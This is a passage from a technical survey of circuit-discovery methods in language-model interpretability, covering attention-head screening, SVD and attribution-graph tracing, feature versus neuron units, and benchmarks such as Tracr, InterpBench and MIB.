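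Four heads appeared only in the indirect-object circuit and three only in the colour circuit. A shortlist from the first task would have held 29 of the model's 384 heads, including 25 of the 28 needed for the second. However, the three missing heads carry the information about which object the question asks for. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about the same as guessing among the three colours.

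The inhibition heads illustrate the opposite problem, because a screen could easily include them even though they don't help in the colour task. They are active in that task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, and corrupting them slightly improves the result. They could help with the right input. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent.

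The two tasks are similar because both require the model to choose one of several words and copy it. Merullo and colleagues note that the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 Small shares essentially no heads with the indirect-object circuit.

Circuits for related tasks overlap more in other models as well. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a small transformer on ten string operations, such as copying, reversing, or swapping the first and last symbols. They identified the circuit for each operation by learning a mask over individual activations. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30, measured as the number of shared activations divided by the number of distinct activations in the two circuits combined. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped with each other by 0.36 to 0.42. The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the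 others.

The lower overlap figures are weak evidence of reuse, because the largest circuit kept 39 per cent of activations and two random circuits of that size would overlap by 0.24. Overlap also doesn't guarantee that one circuit can perform another's task. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting share many activations but do worse on one another's tasks than some circuits with less overlap. Combining circuits sometimes helped. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could copy a string and double its last symbol, but together they did so 78 per cent of the time.

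Parts can also recur because every task needs them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. For circuits found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, the shared parts were mostly MLP blocks and a few general-purpose heads. A head that appears in many circuits is therefore worth testing on a new task, but its recurrence is weak evidence of what it does there.

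### The same task with different heads

The six patterns also leave out many of the heads that models use for particular tasks. Of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit of Wang and colleagues, nine are previous-token, duplicate-token or induction heads. The other 17 are S-inhibition heads and various name movers, and the original screen has no pattern for them.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, added screens for name movers, S-inhibition heads and other task-specific patterns, and applied them to four tasks in the same three billion-parameter models. In the successor task the model continues a series such as the days of the week. In variable binding it reads where two people live and has to name one person's city. The table lists the group of heads whose removal hurt most, with the change in accuracy in percentage points:

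| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token (−82) | S-inhibition (−32) | Name movers (−18) |
| Greater-Than | Heads attending to the start year (−69) | No group above 1 point | Previous-token (−6) |
| Successor | Successor heads (−38) | Successor heads (−81) | Previous-token (−58) |
| Variable binding | Heads attending to the right city (−16) | Previous-token (−32) | Previous-token (−38) |

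On the indirect-object task, the previous-token heads are essential in Pythia, but removing them raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. Removing the induction heads, which play an important part in GPT-2 Small's circuit, lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points in each of the three models. A shortlist based on GPT-2 Small would have contained the wrong heads for at least some of these models.

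Some entries in the table are less certain than others. The successor heads in OLMo are all in the first layer, where removing five random heads caused an average drop of 57.5 points. Xu repeated the random controls ten times for the task-specific groups but did not publish repeated controls for the previous-token heads, many of which are also in early layers. Some effects also do not show up in accuracy. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy on the indirect-object task almost unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

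Heads that match the expected attention pattern can still reduce accuracy on the task. For variable binding in Pythia, the screen first picked five heads that attend to the correct city, but removing them raised accuracy from 49.0 to 86.4 per cent. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the city. After Xu excluded all first-token heads, the screen found a different group whose removal lowered accuracy by 16 points.

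The same correction failed in OLMo, where 78 per cent of heads are first-token heads. All five heads picked for variable binding were of that type. Removing them one at a time showed that three helped, one hurt and one made no difference. The replacements that were not first-token heads had almost no effect. A head's main pattern is therefore a poor reason to exclude it, and Xu recommends testing each selected head separately.

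Because testing the selected heads cannot reveal what the screen left out, one can also measure the faithfulness of the whole shortlist, as Andersen and colleagues did for their merged lists. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, 54 heads preserved 93 per cent of the logit difference, so the list had lost little. On Greater-Than, 37 heads preserved 73 per cent, while eight heads previously found by path patching on the full model preserved 80 per cent. One of those eight was missing from the list.

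## Tracing back from a chosen head or feature

An attention pattern shows where a head attends but not why. A researcher who has found an induction head by screening can use it as the endpoint and search backwards for what made it attend to a particular token. The endpoint can also be a *feature*, a direction in the model's activations that represents a recognisable property, such as being inside square brackets. Most of these searches analyse one prompt at a time and don't need a corrupted version of it.

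### The few directions behind an attention score

A head's attention score depends on the matrix W_Qᵀ W_K. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, use singular value decomposition to split this matrix into simple terms. Each term k has a query direction uₖ, a key direction vₖ and a strength σₖ, so the score from position i to position j becomes

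score(i, j) = Σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · xⱼ).

A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 such terms. Franco and Crovella find the ones that matter on a given prompt by discarding as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 6, 3, 1, 0.5 and −1.5, the last three cancel out and the first two add up to the whole score. In GPT-2 Small, 20 or fewer terms usually remained, and often just two or three.

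The number of terms each head uses fits its function. On 256 indirect-object prompts, the previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on one term and the S-inhibition head 8.6 on about six. The duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected of a head that compares whole tokens.

Singular directions are always perpendicular, but a model's features may not be, so the two could easily differ. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this in a small model whose features they could observe directly. They trained a head to attend whenever one feature was present in the query and another in the key, and the head's strongest pair of singular directions aligned with those two features. They proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if the features overlap only a little. The true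 features of GPT-2 and Pythia are unknown, so there they could test only a consequence of alignment, and they confirmed that each attention score comes from only a few terms.

### From an induction head to its previous-token head

Take the prompt "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" again, where the induction head attends from the second "Durs" (position 6) to "ley" (position 3). Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers per position. The first is positive for the token "Durs" and negative for "ley", and the second is the mark for "the token before was 'Durs'". Let the streams be

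x₆ = (2, 0.1) and x₃ = (−2, 1.6),

and let the head's matrix W_Qᵀ W_K have the rows (0, 4) and (1, 0). Its two terms are then:

| Term | Query direction | Key direction | Strength | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 4 | 2 × 4 × 1.6 = 12.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 × 1 × (−2) = −0.2 |

The second term is noise by the rule above. The first matches the current token with the mark, so the search has to find out which component wrote the mark at position 3. Suppose the stream there is the sum of three outputs:

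- the embedding of "ley", (−4, 0);
- the previous-token head, (0, 1.5);
- another early head, (2, 0.1).

The other head has the larger output, but almost none of it lies along the key direction (0, 1). The previous-token head wrote 1.5 along that direction and the other head wrote 0.1, so the previous-token head supplied 94 per cent of their combined contribution. The composition score could also link two heads, but it compares their weights as a whole and ignores the prompt.

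### Tracing the indirect-object circuit

Franco and Crovella turned this into a recursive search:

1. Start from a head that puts more than half of its attention on one earlier token, other than the first token of the text.
2. Find the few terms that carry the score.
3. Measure how much each earlier head wrote along the query directions at the current token and along the key directions at the attended one, weighting each direction by √σₖ.
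4. Keep the smallest set of heads that supplies at least 70 per cent of the total.
5. Repeat from each of these heads if it also attends mainly to one token.

They started from the three name movers of the indirect-object circuit and ran the model only once on each prompt. The heads on the most frequent edges matched the circuit of Wang and colleagues with precision 0.52 and recall 0.69. Some of the other heads the search found may still be relevant. Head 2.8, for instance, attends to the verb and feeds both the previous-token head 4.11 and the S-inhibition head 8.6.

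To test an edge, Franco and Crovella subtracted from the residual stream only the part that the earlier head had written along the chosen directions. This barely changed the stream, whose cosine similarity to the original generally stayed above 0.999. Yet for almost every edge they tested, removing that part lowered the logit difference, and adding a second copy raised it. The edges therefore seem to carry information that the model uses. However, the trace leaves out MLP layers, and Franco and Crovella suspect that their noise rule lets too much through.

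### Removing signals until the head stops attending

In a follow-up, Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, looked for the signals without which a head would not have attended to a token. That method, ACC, used a linear substitute for the softmax. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replaced it with the real softmax in a version called ACC++. For one head and one pair of tokens, ACC++ works as follows:

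1. Split the stream into the outputs of all earlier components, including the embedding and the MLP layers.
2. Pair every component with every singular direction of the head. Each pair is a candidate signal.
3. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
4. Remove the highest-ranked candidate, recompute the attention weight, and repeat until the weight falls below a threshold.

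For a name mover in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the embedding, 108 heads and nine MLP layers come before it, which gives 118 × 64 = 7,552 candidates on the query side alone. Most drop out quickly. A signal that raises the scores of all positions equally, for example, has no effect on the softmax. On the indirect-object task, the resulting circuits were much smaller than those from ACC:

| Model | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ | Signals with a description that beats chance |
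|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

For the last column, a language model described each signal after reading passages where it was strong, and a judge model tried to use the description to tell such passages from random ones. In Gemma, the judge did better than chance for fewer than a third of the signals, even though that is an easy standard to meet.

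Tracing a separate circuit for each prompt can show differences that an average would hide. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads in GPT-2 Small mark "Kelly" with a signal that the language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and the name mover 9.9 responds to it. When the right answer is the first of the two names, that signal doesn't help, and 9.9 instead receives more general signals about repetition and structure. Pythia's circuits depended less on the order of the names and more on the wording of the sentence.

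ACC++ can find that an MLP layer wrote a signal but not what caused the layer to write it. It also traces only what affects where a head attends, so it can miss a component that just supplies content for the head to copy. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) divide up queries and keys differently in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, using contrasts in the covariance between queries and keys to find interpretable low-rank parts.

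### Feature circuits and attribution graphs

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for a single concept. A *transcoder* has the same form but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It can therefore replace the layer when researchers trace a circuit. Both compute

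f = ReLU(W_E x + b), output = W_D f,

where x is the input and f the list of feature activations.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, explain why the replacement helps. In an ordinary MLP layer, the effect of one feature on the output depends on what else is active. In a transcoder, each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier features, and the only nonlinear step is its own ReLU. Attention heads are also linear once their attention patterns are frozen. An active feature's effect on a later active feature is then its activation multiplied by a weight, and one can build an *attribution graph* backwards:

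1. Choose a logit or a feature as the endpoint.
2. Calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to it.
3. Keep the largest contributors and treat them as new endpoints.
4. Continue back to the embeddings.

Suppose two features have activations of 4 and 3 and connect to the endpoint with weights of 0.5 and 0.2. They contribute 2 and 0.6, which add up to the endpoint's activation of 2.6. Ge and colleagues compute all the contributions in one backward pass and stop it at any feature whose contribution falls below a threshold. Pruning after a complete pass would still credit features for routes through other features that are no longer in the graph. On 20 indirect-object prompts, stopping early consistently recovered more of the logit than pruning afterward for a given graph size.

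An intermediate feature can also serve as the endpoint of the search. In GPT-2 Small, Ge and colleagues traced back from a feature that is active inside square brackets. Opening brackets activate it and closing brackets suppress it, both through the same attention head in layer 1.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* extended the approach with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can each write to several later layers. It used them to build attribution graphs for an 18-layer language model.

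### Why attention needs separate treatment

Freezing the attention patterns makes the attribution graph linear, but the graph then doesn't show why each pattern formed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph showed a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this isn't a useful explanation, because it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another token.

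The attention score can be divided among features too, but each contribution involves a pair of them. If feature p is active in the query and feature q in the key, the pair contributes

f_p · f_q · (d_pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_q),

where d is the direction in which a feature writes. The pairs, together with terms for biases and reconstruction errors, add up to the score.

Ge and colleagues had already used such pairs to trace induction in GPT-2 Small. In a sentence where "WebM" occurs twice, they started from a feature that is active on the second "Web" and predicts "M". Most of its activation came from "M" features at the first "M", through head 5.1, an induction head. That head's attention score came mainly from a "Web" feature in the query and a "preceded by Web" feature in the key. The key feature came mainly through head 2.2, one of the two previous-token heads that Wang and colleagues had found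 by path patching. The search had therefore recovered the classic two-head circuit starting from one feature, without using a list of heads.

In a larger model, the first step is to find which heads carry an edge. If two features are several layers apart, information can travel between them through many chains of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, there are 13⁴ = 28,561 possible chains across four layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. However, the MLP layers are then no longer linear, so the contributions through them may hold only for the prompt under study.

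For "Aunt Sally", the important heads matched features for names of aunts and uncles in the query and the key, and also attended to names in general. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of these heads, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads, probably because other heads would otherwise have taken over. An earlier group of heads had carried "Aunt" to the first "Sally", as previous-token heads would, but these heads matched first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". The researchers had not yet examined the role of position. So induction in Haiku seems to use meaning as well as exact repetition.

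Sometimes the heads, rather than the features, explain why a model's answers differ. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The features on "banana" are similar for both questions, but different heads carry them forward. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer to "No".

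Kamath and colleagues explain the score before the softmax, but attention depends on how that score compares with other tokens' scores. They can inspect the competing scores by hand but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. ACC++ has an advantage here because it measures the effect on the final attention weight.

### Error nodes

SAEs and transcoders never reproduce a model's activations perfectly. Many researchers add the missing part back as an *error node*, so that the rest of the model receives the right input. Nobody can interpret an error node, so a trace that reaches one ends there. Kamath and colleagues found that Haiku picks the right option in a multiple-choice question by attending to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. They could not determine in detail how the model computes that feature, because error nodes hid the inputs it receives from other tokens.

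Error nodes can also distort comparisons between circuits, as *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* explains. A worse SAE leaves more of the activation in its error node, so a circuit that includes that node needs fewer features to be faithful. The worse SAE can therefore appear to produce a better circuit. Ge and colleagues remove the error nodes before pruning the graph, which avoids this problem but leaves out whatever the nodes contributed.

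### A success in Gemma and a failure in GPT-2

The Gemma project used no error nodes. It placed four SAEs in the residual stream, about ten layers apart, and learned a mask over their features, much as the mask methods described earlier do. One circuit reached a faithfulness of 95 per cent with fewer than 20 features in total.

The circuits also helped the researchers predict a mistake by the model. When Gemma 9B looks up a name in a Python dictionary, features that detect repeated tokens help it decide whether the name is there. These features respond to any repetition, so the researchers built a dictionary in which "Ethan" was a value instead of a key. Looking up "Ethan" should cause an error message, but the model gave the error message a probability of only 8 per cent and gave 66 per cent to "1", the first digit of an age. The test used the full model, but only one prompt.

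Because the SAEs are ten layers apart, such a circuit shows which information the model needs at four points but not how or where the model computes it. The indirect-object task needed many more features because every name has to pass through all four SAEs.

An earlier method by Marks and colleagues uses SAEs throughout the model and estimates the edges between SAE features from gradients. A replication on five prompts in GPT-2 Small shows how hard the connections are to explain. It examined the feature with the most influence on each prediction, and only two of the five features matched the model's top prediction. One predicted a closing bracket after "Copyright (C", and the other predicted "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Good morning starshine, the Earth says", which the model continues with "hello", the top feature was about computer code.

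The two good features didn't lead to an explanation either. For each, two of the three strongest inputs had no clear meaning, and the third was a feature for casual exclamations. The replication's conclusion was that separate approximations at each layer don't combine into an explanation, and that cross-layer transcoders may do better. Five prompts are too few to rule out the method, but they show that individual features can be understandable even when the graph isn't.

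### Interference weights

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. Describing the model in general would require reading the weights between its features, but many of those weights are misleading. A model has more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features cannot all be perpendicular. For example, three directions in a plane can be at most 120 degrees apart, and each then has a component of −0.5 along each of the other two. This kind of overlap connects unrelated features. Connections that are useless or harmful to the model are called *interference weights*. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding them was the main reason for studying single prompts.

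*Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives clear examples of interference weights in a one-layer transformer. The model's largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but other parts of the model outweigh it, so its effect is small. Someone who read the direct weights from "IN" in order of size would see this one first.

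Turner and colleagues therefore ranked the weights by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But some 100 million weights remained, because writing out every connection had turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. In a sample, almost half of the weights helped the predictions on average. So filtering out interference is not enough to make even this tiny model easy to read, and the researchers suspect that a better choice of units would help more.

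### The dispute over neurons and features

Feature circuits rest on the assumption that single neurons are a poor unit because they respond to unrelated things, a property called *polysemanticity*. Several groups challenged this in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work should have compared SAE features with the activations of an MLP layer's neurons, instead of with the output the layer produces by mixing those activations. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. With relevance patching instead of integrated gradients, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness, and the neuron circuits were as small as the SAE ones. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no error nodes.

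*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Goodfire, makes a broader case. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. A judge model using these descriptions could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

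Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for polysemanticity. In this view, most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have grown from one idea into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

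Some of the evidence for learned features dates from 2023, when Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Learned features also score higher than neurons on automated tests of interpretability, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). Turner and colleagues still regard neurons as typically polysemantic and find weights between features generally easier to read than weights between neurons, though several of their own transcoder's features were also polysemantic.

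Transcoder features and MLP neurons often overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, nearly half of the active features closely matched single neurons, with almost the same input and output directions and similar activations. The strongest neuron activations were also about as interpretable as those of the transcoders.

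Neurons are therefore a reasonable first choice for tracing MLP layers, especially late ones, since they need no extra training. The results so far don't show that neurons are enough in every case. Subject–verb agreement is a simple task, distinguishing the passages that activate a neuron from random text is an easy test, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

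Switching to neurons also doesn't explain attention. Arora, Wu and colleagues freeze the attention patterns when they compute their scores, as the first attribution graphs did. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a third kind of unit, small components of the weight matrices, including the query and key matrices. One of its traces follows a query in a layer-2 head back to the output of layer-1 attention, which had brought in information about a closing angle bracket. The head's active key components were at an opening angle bracket, and two of them respond to opening brackets and similar delimiters in general.

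## Known circuits as tests of search methods

Many of the searches described so far looked successful because they found heads that earlier researchers had already identified. To make this check systematic, researchers can compare a search's results with a known circuit, called the *reference circuit*, and count each returned edge as right if it appears there and wrong if it doesn't. The result depends on how far the reference circuit can be trusted. Researchers have obtained reference circuits by studying a trained model by hand, by compiling a program into a model's weights, and by training a model to follow a chosen circuit.

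### Marking a search edge by edge

Two numbers describe how well a search did:

true-positive rate = reference edges found / all reference edges

false-positive rate = other edges returned / all other edges in the graph.

The four-node example used to explain ACDC has six edges. Suppose the reference circuit is the chain embedding → A → B → output, which leaves three edges outside it. Lowering ACDC's threshold gives these results:

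| Threshold | Edges kept | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 3/3 | 0/3 |
| 0.003 | 4 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.0001 | 6 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

Each row gives one point on a *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. The area under the curve is 1 here because one threshold recovers the chain exactly. A long random ranking of edges would score about 0.5. Conmy and colleagues join the points pessimistically, with steps instead of sloping lines, so a method that returns only a few distinct circuits can score well below 0.5.

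A search result's score depends heavily on which edges the reference circuit includes. The edge from the embedding to B supplies 0.2 of the logit difference of 3, so a researcher could reasonably include it. The circuit found at a threshold of 0.01 would then have a true-positive rate of 3/4, and the one found at 0.003 would match the reference perfectly.

A circuit with a low false-positive rate can also include many wrong edges, because most of a model's edges lie outside any given circuit. ACDC's 68-edge circuit for Greater-Than has a false-positive rate of 0 and a true-positive rate of 0.26. A search that found all 262 reference edges and 1 per cent of the model's other edges would be close to the ideal corner of the graph, but 322 of its 584 edges would be wrong.

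### Circuits found by hand

Researchers who found circuits by hand mostly described groups of heads and how the groups connect. To get an answer key for edges, Conmy and colleagues linked whole groups to each other, as described earlier for Greater-Than. For the indirect-object circuit, they also added all the connections between the heads and the MLP layers. The resulting key had 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested individually. For Greater-Than, the original circuit included every early connection into the queries of certain middle-layer heads. Those connections would have made up more than half of the key, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLP layers, a choice they call a compromise.

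They also ran each key as a circuit, to see how well it reproduces the model:

| Task and metric | Edges in the key | Full model | Key alone | KL divergence of the key | ACDC's area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, logit difference | 1,041 | 4.11 | 3.24 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Greater-Than, probability difference | 262 | 84% | 72% | 0.078 | 0.85 |
| Python documentation, logit difference | 37 | 0.48 | −1.6 | 1.1 | 0.98 |

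ACDC scored highest on the documentation task, where the answer key describes the model least accurately. A high area under the curve therefore shows that the search result matches the circuit researchers found, which may be incomplete. Their original circuit for this task had eight heads and lacked head 1.0, which they added later because it improved performance. ACDC also found head 1.0, and its edges would have counted as false positives if the key had contained only the original eight heads.

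Tests on the three known circuits also don't settle which method is best, because the result depends on the metric. When the methods used KL divergence, ACDC had the largest area under the curve on all three tasks, ahead of Subnetwork Probing and the gradient-based head ranking. When they used each task's own metric, ACDC led only on the documentation task. The head ranking led on the indirect-object task (0.84 against 0.59 for ACDC), and Subnetwork Probing led on Greater-Than (0.81 against 0.46 for ACDC).

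### Induction without an answer key

Although researchers understand the mechanism of induction well, Conmy and colleagues had no complete list of the edges that their two-layer model uses for it. The familiar account explains less than a third of what the model's induction heads do on ordinary text. An answer key built from that account would have omitted some edges that the model uses, so those edges would have counted as mistakes when a search method found them.

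Conmy and colleagues therefore plotted each circuit's KL divergence from the full model, measured on held-out text, against its number of edges. A method is better if its circuits match the model's predictions more closely with the same number of edges. Divergence is a proxy for the true-positive rate, since a circuit that lacks an important part should predict badly, and edge count is a proxy for the false-positive rate, since a small circuit has less room for irrelevant parts.

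This comparison doesn't rely on earlier work being complete, but it can't establish that the edges are correct. Two circuits with different edges could have the same size and divergence. This is a practical concern because two of the three methods found subgraphs that partly imitated induction in the shuffled network described earlier.

### Circuits compiled from programs

The correct answer to a circuit search is certain only if someone built the circuit. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short programs in a language called RASP into transformer weights. RASP has two kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each position separately, and the compiler turns it into an MLP layer. The other selects positions and averages their values, and the compiler turns it into an attention head.

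One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "a x b x", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP layer writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these numbers over all positions up to the current one. Because the standard architecture alternates attention and MLP layers, the model also has one attention layer and one MLP layer that do nothing. Conmy and colleagues used this program, whose reference circuit has 10 edges, and another that reverses a list, whose reference circuit has 15.

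Compiled models differ a lot from trained ones. The compiler reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, while trained models seem to pack many features into shared dimensions. Compiled models also have no layer normalisation, and most of their weights and activations are zero. Lindner and colleagues can compress the stream so that variables share dimensions, but the components that do nothing remain.

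These differences affect which settings look best. ACDC recovered the two programs perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but with corrupted activations its area was 0.68 and 0.20. Zero may work well because it is the normal value of an inactive component in these models. On the three hand-found circuits, with KL divergence as the metric, zeros made ACDC worse. Its area on the indirect-object task, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.54. Someone who tuned ACDC on compiled models alone would have chosen the wrong setting for GPT-2. Compiled models are better suited to catching plain errors, such as a search that can't recover a ten-edge circuit under any setting.

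### Models trained towards a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to combine a known circuit with realistic weights in *InterpBench*, a collection of 86 small transformers. The target is a compiled program for 85 of them. For the other, it is a simplified indirect-object circuit with a duplicate-token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover.

They start with a transformer that has more heads than the program needs and assign each part of the program to a component. Training then has three aims:

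1. On an ordinary input, the transformer gives the right answer.
2. When a component in the circuit takes its value from a different input, the transformer's output changes exactly as the program's does under the same swap.
3. When a component outside the circuit takes its value from a different input, the output stays the same.

An earlier method had only the first two aims. Under those aims, the component assigned to a step of the program can respond correctly to every swap while spare components also influence the result, which would make the supposed answer key wrong. Gupta and colleagues found such effects in models trained with this earlier method. With the third aim added, swapping the values of components outside the circuit had little effect.

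The new models' weights resemble those of ordinary trained transformers much more than compiled weights do. When the researchers ran ACDC on eleven tasks and ablated whatever it rejected, the new models' accuracy also tracked that of ordinary models more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did. However, setting components outside the circuit to zero changed the new models' output, perhaps because training lets those components supply a constant that the rest of the model needs. The circuit is therefore a reliable answer key for testing searches that swap or average activations, but a less reliable one for searches that set them to zero.

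On 16 of these models, ACDC recovered the circuits better than EAP and both the node and edge versions of Subnetwork Probing. A randomly chosen ACDC result beats a randomly chosen result from the node version about 74 per cent of the time. ACDC's results did not differ significantly from those of EAP-IG, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two are equally good. However, a comparison on only 16 models could easily miss a real difference.

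Gupta and colleagues also noticed that gradients in these models are very small, possibly because they trained each one to a perfect score. This would put EAP and Subnetwork Probing at a disadvantage that they may not have in ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues regard their collection as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on these simple models will also fail on large ones, but the small gradients are a reason to doubt that. A method that succeeds on these models may still fail on a language model, since each of them carries out only one short algorithm and a language model carries out a great many.

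Mueller and colleagues trained one more model in this style, for the indirect-object task, and got a different ranking of methods. EAP scored 0.73 and two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.71 and 0.81, while exact patching of every edge scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random rankings. Yet exact patching produced the most faithful circuits for the same task in GPT-2 Small. Its low score comes from a single model and may be partly due to the smaller number of examples they could feasibly run it on.

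### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

That model is a small part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. The rest of its circuit track uses ordinary language models, whose true circuits are not known for certain, so it scores circuits by faithfulness instead. These models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks, which do not include induction, are identifying indirect objects, addition, subtraction, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard school science questions. There are 12 pairs of a task and a model, after leaving out combinations such as GPT-2 Small on multiple choice, where it gets 6 per cent right.

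Anyone can submit a ranking of edges or nodes, or a set of circuits of different sizes, to a public leaderboard, which scores submissions on hidden prompts. For the indirect-object task, the hidden prompts contain names and objects that are not in the public data.

The benchmark defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty)),

where m is the average logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt, and "empty" is the model with every component corrupted. A value of 0 means that the circuit restores nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways:

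- The *circuit performance ratio (CPR)* is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The *circuit-model distance (CMD)* is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

CPR is useful for finding the parts of a model that help with a task, while CMD is useful for finding all the parts that affect it, including those that work against the right answer. The benchmark therefore builds circuits from the parts with the highest positive scores for CPR and the largest absolute scores for CMD. For EAP-IG on the indirect-object task in Gemma, selecting by positive scores gave a CPR of 3.20, and selecting by absolute scores gave a CMD of 0.04. Circuits built only from helpful edges leave out the edges that work against the right name, so they prefer that name much more strongly than the full model does.

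EAP-IG had the best average on both measures when the benchmark appeared. Exact patching was practical for only three of the pairs:

| Method | CPR: GPT-2, indirect object | CPR: Qwen, indirect object | CPR: Qwen, multiple choice | CMD: GPT-2, indirect object | CMD: Qwen, indirect object | CMD: Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
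| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Learned mask | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

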